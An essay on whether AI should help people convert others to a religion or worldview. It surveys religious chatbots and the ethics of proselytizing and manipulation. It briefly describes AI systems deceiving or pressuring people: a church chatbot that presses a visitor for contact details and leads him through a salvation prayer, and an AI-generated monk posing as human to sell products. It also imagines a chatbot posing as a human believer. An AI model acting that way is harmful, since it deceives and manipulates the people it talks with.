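# Should AI Help People Convert Others to Their Religion or Worldview?

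## What people ask AI to do, and the terms needed

Religious conversion means adopting a religion one did not hold before. People have long tried to convert others through preaching, letters, friendship, schooling and sometimes force. Since about 2023 they have also used AI chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that write fluent text in reply to typed requests. A believer can ask one to draft an invitation to a sceptical friend, and a mission can put one on its website to talk with strangers at any hour. Someone who hopes to talk a relative out of a faith can ask for the best objections to it. The companies that build these programs therefore have to decide what their products should do when one person wants help changing what another believes about God, death and how to live.

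### Conversion, deconversion and proselytizing

*Conversion* can mean a change in belief, practice or membership, and these do not always happen together. Someone may come to believe but never join, or may join in order to marry while believing very little. Religions also differ in how people join. A new Muslim declares that there is no god but God and that Muhammad is his messenger. Most churches baptize converts, and in most countries a new Bahá'í fills out a card. A rabbi may at first discourage someone who wants to become Jewish.

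A *worldview* is a comprehensive view of what exists and how to live. Christianity and secular humanism each provide one, so a person can convert to humanism as well as to Christianity. An opinion about tax rates is too narrow to count. *Deconversion* means giving up a religion, whether or not another worldview replaces it.

*Proselytizing* means trying to convert another person. The word comes from the Greek for "newcomer", but many English speakers now use it as a reproach. In that sense, according to the World Council of Churches (a fellowship of Christian churches), it means seeking converts by unjust means such as coercion or bribery. The neutral sense suits the question of AI better because it leaves open whether a given attempt is wrong, and it applies to an atheist trying to win over a churchgoer as well as to a missionary.

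The same person can convert, proselytize and deconvert. The Australian Prayer Network's *He Preached Islam to 100K, Now He Follows Jesus* describes how a man called Kieos converted to Islam, proselytized for it to a large online audience, and later left it for Christianity, which was both a deconversion and a conversion. Some relatives stopped talking to him after he became a Muslim. He admits that in live broadcasts he defended things he was privately questioning. The Network is a Christian organization and presents his story as good news, but his former audience may well have seen it differently.

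Religious traditions differ on whether believers must seek converts. Christians who do so usually cite the Great Commission, the command at the end of Matthew's Gospel to "make disciples of all nations". In *The use of AI in proclamation evangelism* (Evangelical Focus, 2026), Gretchen Huizinga calls proclaiming the gospel a "non-negotiable" part of Christian witness. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2026) counted 87,000 serving missionaries in June and expected the number to pass its record within weeks. Muslims regard *dawah*, inviting others to Islam, as a duty of the community as a whole. The Quran tells them to invite "with wisdom" and rules out compulsion in religion.

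Judaism, Zoroastrianism and most Hindu schools do not seek converts, and the Druze and the Yazidis accept none. The division into missionary and non-missionary religions goes back to an 1873 lecture by the scholar Max Müller, but it is rough. The Arya Samaj, a Hindu reform movement, campaigned to bring Muslims and Christians back to Hinduism. Chabad, an Orthodox Jewish movement, reaches out to Jews who are not observant. It also encourages non-Jews to keep the Seven Laws of Noah, a short moral code, without trying to convert them to Judaism. Bahá'ís must teach their religion but may not press it aggressively on anyone.

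Because of these differences, a rule that an AI should refuse every request to spread a religion would affect believers unequally, even if it applied to everyone. It would withhold help with something that many Christians and Muslims consider an obligation, while a Druze would lose nothing.

### Writer, chatbot, adviser

The *requester* is the person or organisation that asks an AI for help, and the *recipient* is the person whose beliefs the requester wants to change. A *seeker* is someone who asks about a religion for their own sake. An AI can have three different roles in relation to these people.

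AI can serve as a writer, drafting text that the requester sends under his or her own name, with or without edits. *Save time and multiply your marketing creativity with ChatGPT*, ResourceUMC's guide for United Methodist churches, gives the example of a Facebook comment from someone who calls churchgoers hypocrites and would rather stay home. ChatGPT drafted two replies, one expressing regret for the bad experience and asking the commenter to "give us another chance". Need Him Global, a ministry whose responders talk with seekers live, allows some use of AI for writing under a policy described in its *Artificial Intelligence in Evangelism and Faith*. AI never replaces the live conversation, and responders who use it must check the material against the Bible and make the answer personal.

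Believers also publish chatbot answers as arguments for their religion. On 2 May 2025 an anonymous Muslim blog posted *This Is How ChatGPT Chose Islam*, which compares religions on points such as internal consistency and the preservation of scripture and concludes in favor of Islam. The following month a Christian columnist in The Washington Times called ChatGPT's case for Christianity "deeply fascinating". Movieguide's *Here’s What ChatGPT Has to Say About Christianity* reports that the pastor Jonathan Pokluda asked ChatGPT to name, in one word, the religion most likely to be true, and posted a video of its reply, "Christianity". ChatGPT supplied material for both conclusions, so its answers are not much of a guide to which religion is true. The posts do show that people on both sides expect a machine's apparent verdict to influence readers.

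The second place is a chatbot that an organisation runs and that talks to recipients itself. Open Forum's *Godbots* (2026), by Adam Fenton and Chris Shannahan of Coventry University, opens with "Apostle Stephen", the online assistant of the Redeemed Christian Church of God, a church founded in Nigeria. When Fenton asked it for details of congregations in Coventry, it pressed him for his contact details, set out seven steps to being "born again" and led him through a prayer for salvation. The two researchers note that other faith groups run assistants that simply give information when a visitor asks. MY Faith Assistant, run by pastor Michael Youssef's ministry Leading The Way, is closer to Apostle Stephen. It answers questions about the Bible, but the ministry also describes it as a way of "reaching the masses with the Gospel". Acts Social's *New digital toolkit launched to provide biblical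 answers to spiritual questions* reported its launch in August 2025. Churches can also adapt an existing chatbot. WORLD's *Christian tech company purchases ministry-focused AI chatbot* reports that early in 2025 the technology company Gloo bought one that individual churches train for themselves and that connects visitors with staff or volunteers.

Finally, an AI can be an adviser to a seeker, with no church or campaign involved. A young woman whom the International Fellowship of Evangelical Students (IFES) calls Alisha had grown up in another religion. During a difficult time, she asked ChatGPT what different religions say about assurance. The reply included a verse from Paul's letter to the Philippians about bringing every worry to God in prayer. She went on to read the Bible and became a Christian, and she kept using ChatGPT to understand the Bible because she knew no Christians who could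 teach her. Later she moved to Melbourne to study and found a student group there. IFES's *Australia* tells the story, and Evangelicals Now's *Woman finds faith through Chat-GPT* retold it on 20 September 2026. IFES is an evangelical movement with an interest in stories like this, and it quotes the verse without the rest of ChatGPT's reply, so a reader cannot judge how balanced the comparison was. On this account, though, nobody had asked the AI to convert anyone. IFES adds that Alisha now longs for her mother to share her faith, so a seeker may later become a requester.

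An AI adviser can be biased even if it has no religious owner. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reported in June on three studies that found AI systems steer people who ask about conversion toward some faiths and away from others. The roles can also overlap, as when a church's chatbot advises a seeker while following the church's instructions. In doubtful cases, it is useful to ask whose purposes the AI is serving and whether the person reading its words can tell.

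### Religious chatbots now in use

People have asked chatbots religious questions from the start. Eliza, a program MIT developed in the 1960s, was asked "Are you God?", the religion scholar Margarita Guillory told Barlow (2026) in *Should You Talk to God Using an App?*. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a progression among Muslims from cassette sermons in the 1970s to websites offering fatwas (scholars' opinions on religious law), then preaching on Instagram, and then chatbots.

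The current wave of religious chatbots took shape in 2023. On the first day of Ramadan that year, Raihan Khan, a 20-year-old student in Kolkata, announced QuranGPT, which answers questions on the basis of the Quran. Traffic crashed it within seven hours. Hundreds of thousands of people have used it since, according to Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand*. Fenton and Shannahan now find chatbots for all the major religions, including a Hindu GitaGPT, a Jewish one in the name of Rabbi Nechemia Coopersmith and a Catholic one called Justin. Individuals and organisations set up most of them without official approval from religious leaders. The makers of KhalsaGPT, a Sikh chatbot, have stopped active work on it because they were concerned about wrong answers on sensitive matters.

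Religious AI products vary a good deal in price and format. KSL's *From 'BuddhaBot' to $1.99 chats with AI Jesus*, an Associated Press report from 2026, describes video calls with an AI-generated Jesus at $1.99 a minute and a Kyoto University chatbot whose first version was trained only on early Buddhist scriptures. Muslimai Global Network's *Muslim AI Companion Launches as Multilingual Islamic Assistant for Global Muslim Community* (2025) announced a product in 36 languages for Muslims and for "those interested in learning about Islam". The Ahmadiyya Muslim community offers an AI search tool for the Quran, which its publication Al Hakam recommends to people casually looking for references, among others.

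Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, told the Associated Press that it is unclear how many people use these tools. The Japan Times reports that some of the apps have had millions of downloads, and the company behind the Catholic chatbot Magisterium AI told The Washington Post in 2025 that it had up to 100,000 users a month. Neither figure is good evidence of regular use, and the second is the company's own claim.

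Even good figures on religious AI use would not show how much of it is proselytizing, because they would include people consulting AI about their own faith, such as Catholics who look up doctrine in Magisterium AI. The Associated Press describes some companies' apps as proselytization tools and others as ways to digitize and search old texts, but does not estimate the share of each. Interest in evangelizing with AI may exceed actual use. The Rev. Chris Hope, who advises churches on AI, said in Axios' *Meet chatbot Jesus* in November 2025 that "there are absolutely opportunities to generate AI bots to evangelize," and added that churches had barely started.

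### Five requests

Most of what is difficult about the subject appears in five invented requests:

1. A woman wants a letter inviting her brother to her church.
2. A man wants arguments to bring his devout wife out of her faith.
3. A volunteer wants messages for a list of recently bereaved people.
4. A group wants a chatbot that approaches thousands of strangers while posing as a human believer.
5. A seeker asks for the strongest case for Islam, for herself.

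These requests differ in who asks, who is affected, what the requester or the AI knows about that person, how many people the message reaches, and what those people learn about where it came from.

| Request | Who asks | Who is affected | Knowledge of that person | Number reached | What that person learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Letter to a brother | His sister | The brother | A lifetime's acquaintance | One | The letter is from her; the AI's part only if she mentions it |
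| 2. Arguments for a wife | Her husband | The wife | Her habits, friendships and perhaps her private doubts | One | He disagrees with her; the AI's part only if he mentions it |
| 3. Messages to mourners | A volunteer | People in mourning | A name, a way to reach them and a recent death | Everyone on the list | Whatever the volunteer puts in the message |
| 4. Chatbot for strangers | A group | The strangers | Little at first, more as each conversation goes on | Thousands | A falsehood: that a human believer is writing |
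| 5. Case for Islam | The seeker | The seeker | What she chooses to type | One | She knows that an AI is answering and that she asked for one side |

Only the seeker asks on her own behalf. The brother, the wife and the mourners haven't asked for anything, and the AI doesn't hear from them. For example, it has only the husband's account of what his wife believes and why he thinks she would be better off without that belief.

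People could get help wording such a letter before AI. Lakeland Baptist's *Evanglistic Letters* offers church members a template with a blank for the friend's name, and it assures the friend that the writer does not mean "to pressure you in any way". Unlike a template, a chatbot can fit the letter to details of the brother's life, such as his divorce, his old quarrel with the pastor, or the hymn he used to like. This is *personalization*, the fitting of a message to what the sender knows about its recipient. *Targeting* comes earlier and means using information to choose whom to approach. The volunteer's list is an example, since every person is on it because somebody has died. Both practices have milder forms in ordinary church life. Axios describes apps that analyse attendance and engagement to tailor a congregation's outreach, and Huizinga mentions algorithms that could deliver the gospel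 to chosen audiences through their social media feeds.

The number of conversations matters partly because a mission that wanted a thousand more used to have to find people to hold them. Those people could get tired, have second thoughts or notice that someone was upset. The group in the fourth request doesn't need people to hold its conversations.

AI characters already pose as human, though the known cases involve selling something other than membership in a religion. Yang Mun, an elderly monk in a saffron robe with more than 2.5 million Instagram followers, is an AI-generated character whose accounts sell books and a healing program, according to an August 2026 Religion News Service story in America Magazine. A woman in Toronto who had saved several of his posts thought he looked like what he claimed to be. Nikki Mirghafori, a Buddhist teacher and AI scientist, searched his page and found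 no notice that he was artificial. By contrast, Shaykh AI, a chatbot based on a Sufi Muslim teacher's work, replied to a question about its identity that it was not a human being or a spiritual authority. *Christian organization uses new AI platform to globally share gospel* (Seale, 2025) reported the launch of Kairos, a Christian outreach tool for Iran and other countries. Its makers also hold that users must know when AI is answering, according to Mission Network News' *New AI tool helps minister in hard-to-reach places*.

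A test of *even-handedness*, which means applying the same standard whichever religion or worldview a request favours, needs two requests that differ only in the direction of the conversion. The first two requests point in opposite directions, one toward a faith and one away from it, but they also differ in other ways. An invitation to a brother differs from a set of arguments aimed at a wife in tone, in closeness and in what the recipient could lose, so an AI might respond differently to the two for reasons that have nothing to do with religion. A fair comparison would keep the same husband, marriage and request for arguments, but make the wife a convinced atheist whom he wants to bring to God.

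## Whether it is wrong to try to convert someone

If trying to convert someone is wrong in itself, the differences between the five requests hardly matter, and an AI should refuse to help with the sister's letter to her brother as firmly as with the chatbot that poses as a believer. Many people who study religion lean toward this view. In *The Logic of Anti-proselytization, Revisited*, Grace Kao describes a "near consensus" among scholars and practitioners that genuine respect for people of other religions requires tolerating religious differences. She notes that people who proselytize must now regularly defend their intentions.

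In *The Ethics of Evangelism* (2011), Elmer John Thiessen, a Canadian philosopher and evangelical Mennonite, defends proselytizing as something people can do well or badly. He sorts the objections into two kinds. Some concern its alleged consequences, such as resentment, division and even holy wars. Others concern the act itself, which critics call inherently arrogant, intolerant or coercive. Thiessen concedes part of the record of harm, but also points to people who found relief from guilt and revivals that improved public morals. Nobody could add up such effects across all religions and centuries, and the total would not settle whether a particular sister should write to her brother to try to convert him. Only an objection to the act itself would justify refusing to help her regardless of what her letter said.

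### The argument from benevolence

The best-known version of this argument comes from an atheist. Penn Jillette, an American magician, made a video about a man who had politely given him a Bible. "How much do you have to hate somebody to not proselytize?" he asked, in a remark that Christianity Today's *Quotation Marks* (2009) reprinted. His reasoning has three premises:

1. A believer sincerely thinks that another person could lose something enormous, such as eternal life, by not knowing a certain truth.
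2. Telling that person might help, and costs little more than some awkwardness.
3. It is unkind not to try to spare someone an enormous loss when trying costs so little.

It follows that a believer who stays silent is being unkind. In *David Shatz and the Puzzle of the Right and the True*, the philosopher Samuel Lebens states a more general principle that does not mention hell. If something is important for a person to know, and you could share it with little or no sacrifice, you ought to try to persuade them of it. An atheist who thinks a friend is wasting her life on a falsehood can appeal to this principle too.

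The first premise is the weak point because it concerns what the believer thinks, which may be false. The Gospel Coalition's *Is It Wrong to Try to Persuade Others to Change Their Beliefs?* compares the believer to an expert in breast cancer diagnostics who meets a woman convinced that she doesn't need a mammogram. But the expert can show her evidence about her risk that doesn't depend on his convictions. A Christian and a Muslim can each use Jillette's argument on the other with equal sincerity, and at least one of them is mistaken about what the other stands to lose. So although the argument is good evidence that a requester may mean well, it does little to show that the recipient will benefit. An AI could not count salvation as a benefit without deciding which religion is true.

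The philosopher Margaret Battin had criticised evangelism on related grounds, arguing that pursuing benefits in the next world on someone else's behalf can be unwarranted paternalism. *In defence of proselytizing* (Baber, 2000) replied by appealing to the benefits religion offers in this life, which are easier to check. For example, the brother might find friends at his sister's church, and an outsider can see whether he does.

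### Mill and the value of a sincere opponent

John Stuart Mill's defence of free discussion does not depend on knowing which religion is true. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that an opinion someone wants to suppress may be true, and that anyone who stops others from hearing it assumes their own infallibility. Even if the opinion is false, Mill thinks people lose by not hearing it, because those who never have to defend a belief come to hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". He tests this argument on belief in God and an afterlife because he considers it one of the cases least favourable to him.

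Mill also thinks it matters who presents the objections. A person who hears them only from his own teachers, along with the refutations, has not really engaged with them. He needs to hear them from people who believe them and "do their very utmost for them". Where a doctrine has no opponents left, Mill wants teachers to argue with the student as an opponent "eager for his conversion" would. On this view, the sister does her brother some good even if her religion is false and he never goes to her church, since he has had to work out why he disagrees.

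Mill argued against governments and public opinion silencing people, but an assistant that declines to draft the sister's letter doesn't silence her, since she can still write it herself. His argument has more force if the assistants that many people write with all decline such requests, because that would make religion harder to argue about than other subjects.

The argument also fits some kinds of proselytizing better than others. Lebens reports that another philosopher, David Shatz, distinguishes *general* proselytizing, such as a book for anyone who cares to read it, from *direct* proselytizing, which aims at a particular person. Mill's remarks on public debate best suit the general kind, but he accepted the direct kind too. He thought people could urge things on an adult who did not want to hear them, as long as the adult remained the final judge. When one writer proposed a campaign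 to force Mormons to give up polygamy, Mill suggested sending missionaries instead.

### Is religion a special case?

People try to change each other's minds about diets, careers and elections, and few consider this immoral in itself, so forbidding only religious persuasion looks arbitrary. According to First Things' *The Jewish Mission*, seeking converts without coercion or deception is no worse than trying to win people over to one's political convictions. In his review of Thiessen's book in Christian Scholar's Review (2012), Wilbert Shenk observes that critics of religious persuasion say little about advertising.

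Christina Reimer, reviewing *The Ethics of Evangelism* in The Conrad Grebel Review, objects to the comparison. Getting a child to try a new food is persuasion, she writes, whereas proselytizing concerns salvation and a person's deepest commitments. Shatz gives a more concrete reason for treating religion differently. Someone who changes her mind about quantum mechanics will probably keep her friends, but changing her religion can strain her ties to family and community and unsettle her sense of who she is.

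This difference is real, but it doesn't separate religion from politics very well. Shatz groups politics with science, but Lebens doubts that politics belongs there now that political affiliation has become so tribal. Marshall argues in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* that political persuasion is also disrespectful, unless something outweighs the disrespect. He assumes that people keep their political beliefs largely for personal reasons, and that their self-esteem as thinkers depends on those beliefs.

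A critic could therefore consistently condemn both religious and political persuasion. Very few people would accept that, since it would make it suspect to argue with an uncle about a referendum. Anyone who thinks that argument is acceptable needs a better reason than the subject being God to object to someone trying to convert their brother.

### Arrogance and identity

A common complaint about proselytizers is that they must think they have the truth and others do not. In an essay quoted in the blog post *against persuasion?*, Avatans Kumar, who heads INDICA, an institute for Indian knowledge systems, says exclusivity is central to proselytizing. He contrasts it with the Hindu teaching that many paths lead to one truth. But someone who accepts that teaching also believes the exclusivist is wrong. Disagreement always involves thinking the other side is mistaken, and saying so openly is no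 more arrogant than thinking it.

Staying silent can be more condescending than trying to persuade someone. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) imagines a professor who meets a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. He is on his way to lecture on this subject and knows the counterarguments, but he keeps them to himself because he thinks she cannot weigh evidence. Galley considers this paternalistic. He is writing about moral and political persuasion, but the same reasoning applies to a sister who says nothing because she thinks her brother is too shallow for theology, though not to one who stays quiet because her brother has asked her to drop the subject. Galley also warns against an "authoritative air", which a persuader has when he expects the other person to see his reasons but leaves no room to argue back.

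Reimer herself objects to the aim of evangelizing. She argues that someone who evangelizes wants to change the other person, and so wants to negate what makes that person other. She draws on Emmanuel Levinas, a Jewish philosopher for whom ethics protects people's freedom to be different. But the brother keeps that freedom, because he can read the letter and stay as he was. Reimer's objection is also awkward to act on, because anyone who talks an evangelical out of evangelizing changes a commitment that the evangelical may hold as deeply as any doctrine.

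Shatz's worry about family and community is harder to answer, because learning even an important truth can do more harm than good. Lebens illustrates the worry with Reuven, who wrongly believes that he was born a Gentile. Reuven accepts the truth of Judaism but lives happily with a devout Christian wife and their seven Christian children. If he learned that he was a Jew by birth, Jewish law would require him to leave her. Lebens thinks that law leaves room for not telling him.

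However, Shatz's reasoning depends on the Jewish view that righteous Gentiles have a place in heaven without converting. Lebens allows that if eternal salvation were at stake, it might be right to override a person's existing ties. A Christian who believes in hell could accept everything Shatz says about the value of those ties and still write the letter. Shatz's argument therefore explains Jewish restraint well, but it is a poor basis for a rule that binds everyone. Lebens has since attempted a broader case in *Proselytism as Epistemic Violence* (2021), but even that opposes only "many forms of proselytism".

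### Communities, colonies and good intentions

Some objections concern groups. Kumar claims that people have "a right to stay in their religion and not be bothered", which BibliaTodo's *No, evangelism isn’t a human rights violation* quotes and disputes. Conversion threatens small communities most. The Druze, for example, accept no converts, so they cannot recruit anyone to replace a member who leaves. But members of a community may want to hear other views, and some may already have doubts. The Berkley Center's *Ranking Rights* notes that there is little agreement on whether individual rights should prevail over group rights here. A group's wish to survive seems a good reason for outsiders not to organise campaigns against it, but a much weaker reason to stop a woman from writing to her brother, an adult member.

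The historical record of attempts to convert people is bad. Psephizo's *Can evangelism be done ethically?* quotes Gavin Wakefield, who trains Church of England clergy and laypeople for mission, on some of the methods Christians have used: promising food to the hungry if they converted, employing only people who attended the right church, and offering a choice between baptism and death. CASE's *The Ethics of Evangelism* (2012), another review of Thiessen's book, mentions the further charge that missions were complicit in colonialism and cultural genocide.

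Thiessen can condemn all of this and still defend proselytizing, because the wrong lay in the threats, the bribes and the conquest. That reply is sound but incomplete. An essay in Religion Dispatches argues that when members of a Christian majority try to convert Jews, they reinforce the majority's privilege, and that these attempts follow centuries of Christian violence. Even a polite leaflet can frighten someone whose grandparents had reason to fear the group handing it out. An AI asked to write such a leaflet should take that into account, even though the same words in a letter between siblings might bother nobody.

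Another worry is that sincere believers will use any means to convert people. Jillette's own example raises it. ChurchPOP quotes him as saying that if he were certain a truck was about to hit you and you didn't believe him, "there's a certain point that I tackle you". In *Locke on Religious Toleration*, the historian Mark Goldie describes a much older case, in which Christians following Augustine took a phrase from one of Jesus's parables, "compel them to come in", as a warrant for coercion. The argument from benevolence seems to justify more force the greater the loss a believer foresees, so any limit on force has to come from somewhere else.

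### Locke and Proast on force

John Locke wrote *A Letter Concerning Toleration* in 1685, just after Louis XIV had withdrawn the legal protection of French Protestants, and it was published in 1689. He argues that true religion consists in inward persuasion, and that prison or confiscation can make people kneel but cannot change what they judge to be true. However, "it is one thing to persuade, another to command," he writes, and everyone may admonish, exhort and reason with a person in error.

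Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, answered the following year in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd*. He granted that force cannot convince anyone, but thought it could work "indirectly and at a distance", by making people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. He observed that most people take their religion from their upbringing or from someone they admire, and afterwards study only their own side. Mill later made much the same complaint and recommended hearing from a sincere opponent. Proast instead proposed a moderate penalty, enough to make a stubborn person reconsider the question. He rejected torture, ruin and execution, partly because they make people hate the religion being imposed.

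Locke replied in *A third letter for toleration* that the penalties end once a dissenter conforms to the national church, and that it is easy to profess a religion in words. Dissenters can therefore escape the penalties without considering the arguments for the church. This is a good objection to Proast's scheme, but it doesn't refute his view that force can indirectly influence belief. Waldron (1988), in *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution*, judges Locke's main argument "inadequate and unconvincing". Force can affect what people believe by affecting what they read and hear.

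The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy* describes several attempts to repair Locke's case, including Richard Vernon's and Alex Tuckness's. Vernon argues that we want to hold our beliefs for the right reasons, and so would not agree to a system in which irrelevant pressures influence them. Tuckness argues that if every ruler followed the rule "use force to promote the true religion", most would promote a false one, because most are wrong about which religion is true.

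These arguments also apply to milder pressure. Suppose the sister says she will stop visiting unless her brother comes to church. By Locke's reasoning, she may get him to attend but cannot make him believe. That should discourage her if she wants him to believe, though it would not discourage a group that only wants members. Suppose the husband in the second request refuses to discuss the family holiday until his wife has read a book on atheism. Proast's reasoning suggests that this might work, because she could find the book convincing. So it would be a mistake to tell the husband that pressure never changes minds. Vernon's objection that her holiday has no bearing on whether God exists is better. Even Proast would not have allowed a private person to impose penalties, which he reserved for rulers and, to a lesser degree, for parents, masters of families and tutors.

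Tuckness's test suits an AI company particularly well because the company writes its assistant's rules for users of every faith and none. If it allowed pressure on behalf of the truth, all of them would claim the exception.

### The sister and the atheist

None of these objections makes the sister's letter wrong. She knows her brother, she doesn't threaten him, and he can ignore the letter. If he had told her to stop, or if he belonged to a minority that her church had a history of harassing, she would need to think harder about whether to send it.

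An atheist might also write to a religious friend to argue that there is no God. When a reader asked the philosopher Alexander George (2005) to compare atheist and religious attempts to persuade, he saw "no relevant difference" between them. In his view, whether either is wrong depends entirely on how persistent, intrusive and manipulative it is. Mill's argument and the comparison with politics apply equally to both letters.

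The argument from benevolence applies somewhat differently to the sister and the atheist. The sister may believe that her brother faces hell, while the atheist can only hope to spare his friend some error, guilt or fear in this life. The friend also has more to lose than the brother. She may lose a congregation she has belonged to since childhood, and by her own beliefs she is risking her soul, while the brother risks little, at least at first. These are reasons for the atheist to write with care and to think about what his friend would have left if he succeeded.

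They are not reasons for an AI to help the sister and refuse him. An AI that gave her more latitude because of hell would be assuming that hell exists, and would favour religions that threaten it over worldviews that don't. It can help with both letters for the simpler reason that each recipient is an adult who knows the writer and is free to reject the reasons given. One of Thiessen's fifteen criteria for ethical methods applies to both writers. It says that whoever proselytizes must grant the other person the same right, so the atheist should be ready for the person he writes to to try to convert him in return.

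## Where religious persuasion becomes manipulation

Alexander George thought that attempts to change someone's religion go wrong by being too persistent, intrusive or manipulative. The brother can judge his sister's persistence by counting her letters, but philosophers still disagree about what would make one of them manipulative. They mostly agree that manipulation differs from both rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) lists ten ways a man called Irving might get a woman called Tonya to do what he wants after his reasons fail to convince her. For example, he could exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, nag her, heighten a fear she already has, or let her know he will withdraw his friendship. Someone could use any of these to bring a relative into a faith or out of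 one.

### Four definitions

The Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an attempt to influence a choice manipulative insofar as it does not "sufficiently" engage the chooser's ability to reflect and deliberate. His clear case is subliminal advertising, which would bypass deliberation altogether. Without the word "sufficiently", his definition would also cover a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice. He adds that victims of manipulation often feel betrayed, with good reason, once they learn what happened. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he describes manipulation as trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice. As a demonstration, he told the interviewer how sad he would be if people disliked his book and mentioned his two children and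 two dogs.

Noggle proposed in 1996 that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it is on something that has little to do with the choice at hand. A guilt trip, for instance, makes people feel guiltier than they have reason to. Philosophers who favour this approach disagree about how to judge whether something is a fault. For Noggle in 1996, and for Claudia Mills, it depends on whether the influencer regards the belief, emotion or reason as a bad one. Others, including Jason Hanna, think it must actually be bad.

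In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their account as especially influential.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Michael Klenk argues that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless. By his definition, a manipulator uses some method to get someone to do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method reveals any reasons the person may have for it. The manipulator may believe that good reasons exist and still not care whether the method shows them. Klenk does not define manipulation as wrong, and he suspects that it is often permissible, as when parents steer children who are too young to grasp the reasons.

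### Six hard cases

The table applies these definitions to six religious cases. The answers are what the definitions seem to imply, not the philosophers' own verdicts. The last case comes from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician and philosopher. He imagined a man who sees the sense in betting on God's existence but cannot believe. Pascal advised him to act like a believer, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief came.

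| Case | Sunstein | Noggle in 1996 | Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preacher who believes in hell describes it vividly and asks people to repent tonight | Depends on how much room they have to think | No, because he thinks their terror is appropriate | No, the appeal to fear is open | No, if he wants the fear to show them a real danger |
| A preacher who doesn't believe in hell gives the same sermon to fill the pews | Same answer as for the believer | Yes | Yes, because listeners assume he believes it | Yes |
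| A choir sings a slow hymn while visitors decide whether to come forward | Borderline | No, if the organisers think the feeling suits the occasion | No, visitors can hear the choir and know why it is singing | Depends on why the organisers chose it |
| A woman truthfully and movingly tells how she stopped drinking after joining a church | No | Usually not | No | No, if she wants to show what faith did for her |
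| A church member befriends a newcomer warmly and drops him after his baptism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pascal advises the man to act as if he believed | Doubtful, because he chooses by reflection a method that works without it | No, because Pascal thinks the resulting belief is true | No, Pascal explains the method | Depends on whether Pascal expects the practice to reveal reasons |

The two sermons contain the same words, so on Sunstein's definition either both are manipulative or neither is, although he would object more strongly to the unbeliever's selfish motive. On Noggle's 1996 definition, only the unbeliever is manipulative, because he is trying to frighten his listeners with something he considers imaginary, while the believer is trying to give them an emotion that he thinks fits their situation. Most people would probably agree with Noggle. But his definition lets sincerity excuse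 too much, because by its standard a preacher who was sure enough of hell could terrify people for hours without manipulating anyone.

Whether the terror is in fact appropriate depends on whether hell exists, so asking about it does not help much. Christians and atheists would have to agree about hell before they could agree on whether the sermon was manipulative, and an AI would need a position on hell before it could help with such a sermon. But Christians and atheists can still agree on whether other parts of the sermon are true, such as a claim that a man in the next village refused to repent and died within the hour.

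Sunstein avoids the theology by asking whether listeners can reflect. In one of his examples, officials warn people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple, without saying that it will rise from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000. The warning is true, but he considers it at least mildly manipulative because it frightens people more than the numbers would. A preacher who tells his listeners that they could die on the way home tonight does something similar. He can reply that even a tiny chance matters when the loss is eternal. That is a serious argument, but he denies people the time they need to consider it if he demands an answer before they leave their seats.

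The weak point in Sunstein's definition is the word "sufficiently". He cites the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's work on "opting, converting, drifting", which suggests that people may not base even large decisions on reasons. If she is right, a strict reading of "sufficiently" would make a great many conversions seem manipulated, including conversions to atheism, while a loose reading would excuse almost any sermon. Feeling also has a proper place in persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that graphic warnings about smoking and appeals to the Golden Rule may work more through feeling than through new facts, and it would be odd to call them all manipulative.

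### Music, testimony and friendship

A visitor to a church expects music and knows that music moves people. Many believers would say the feeling is part of what they want him to learn about God. He can decide for himself later what the experience was worth. But if the organisers had planted volunteers in the crowd to walk forward first, so that he thought strangers were answering the call, he would have a false belief and would not know what was influencing him.

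On Klenk's definition, even the choice of hymn can be manipulative. One music director may pick a hymn because its words explain forgiveness, while another may pick the same hymn because it brings more people forward, and would have used any other song that worked better. Only the second director is careless in Klenk's sense, which means indifferent to whether the hymn helps people understand.

That emphasis on attitude creates a problem in other cases. Suppose the husband in the second request sends his wife a carefully reasoned argument against her faith, but would just as readily have sent her a bad one if he had expected it to work. Klenk would have to call this manipulation, even though she can assess the argument like any other. He can accept this because he does not think manipulation is always wrong, but then calling the husband manipulative does not settle whether anyone should help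 him write.

A true testimony is limited evidence. The woman who stopped drinking shows that this can happen to someone who joins her church. Her story doesn't show that it usually happens, much less that the church's doctrines are true. Noggle counts misplaced attention as a fault, so a church that has hundreds of members' stories and tells only the two most miraculous could manipulate people without saying anything false. Still, all advocates select their material, and listeners know that a church is unlikely to feature disappointed former members.

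The friendship that ends at baptism counts as manipulation under every definition. The newcomer falsely believes that the church member cares about him, he cannot see the condition attached to the friendship, and he will feel betrayed when he finds out. Suppose instead that the church member tells him openly that they will stop being friends unless he joins. This is emotional blackmail, which most people would also call manipulation, even though the newcomer has no false belief and nothing is hidden from him.

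In 1986, the bioethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King classed pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation. One of their examples is a patient who takes a drug because the doctor has made clear that he or she will be upset if the patient refuses. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum do not count open pressure of this kind as manipulation. In their view, a person who knows that someone is playing on her guilt either cannot resist, and so is coerced, or gives in for a bad reason.

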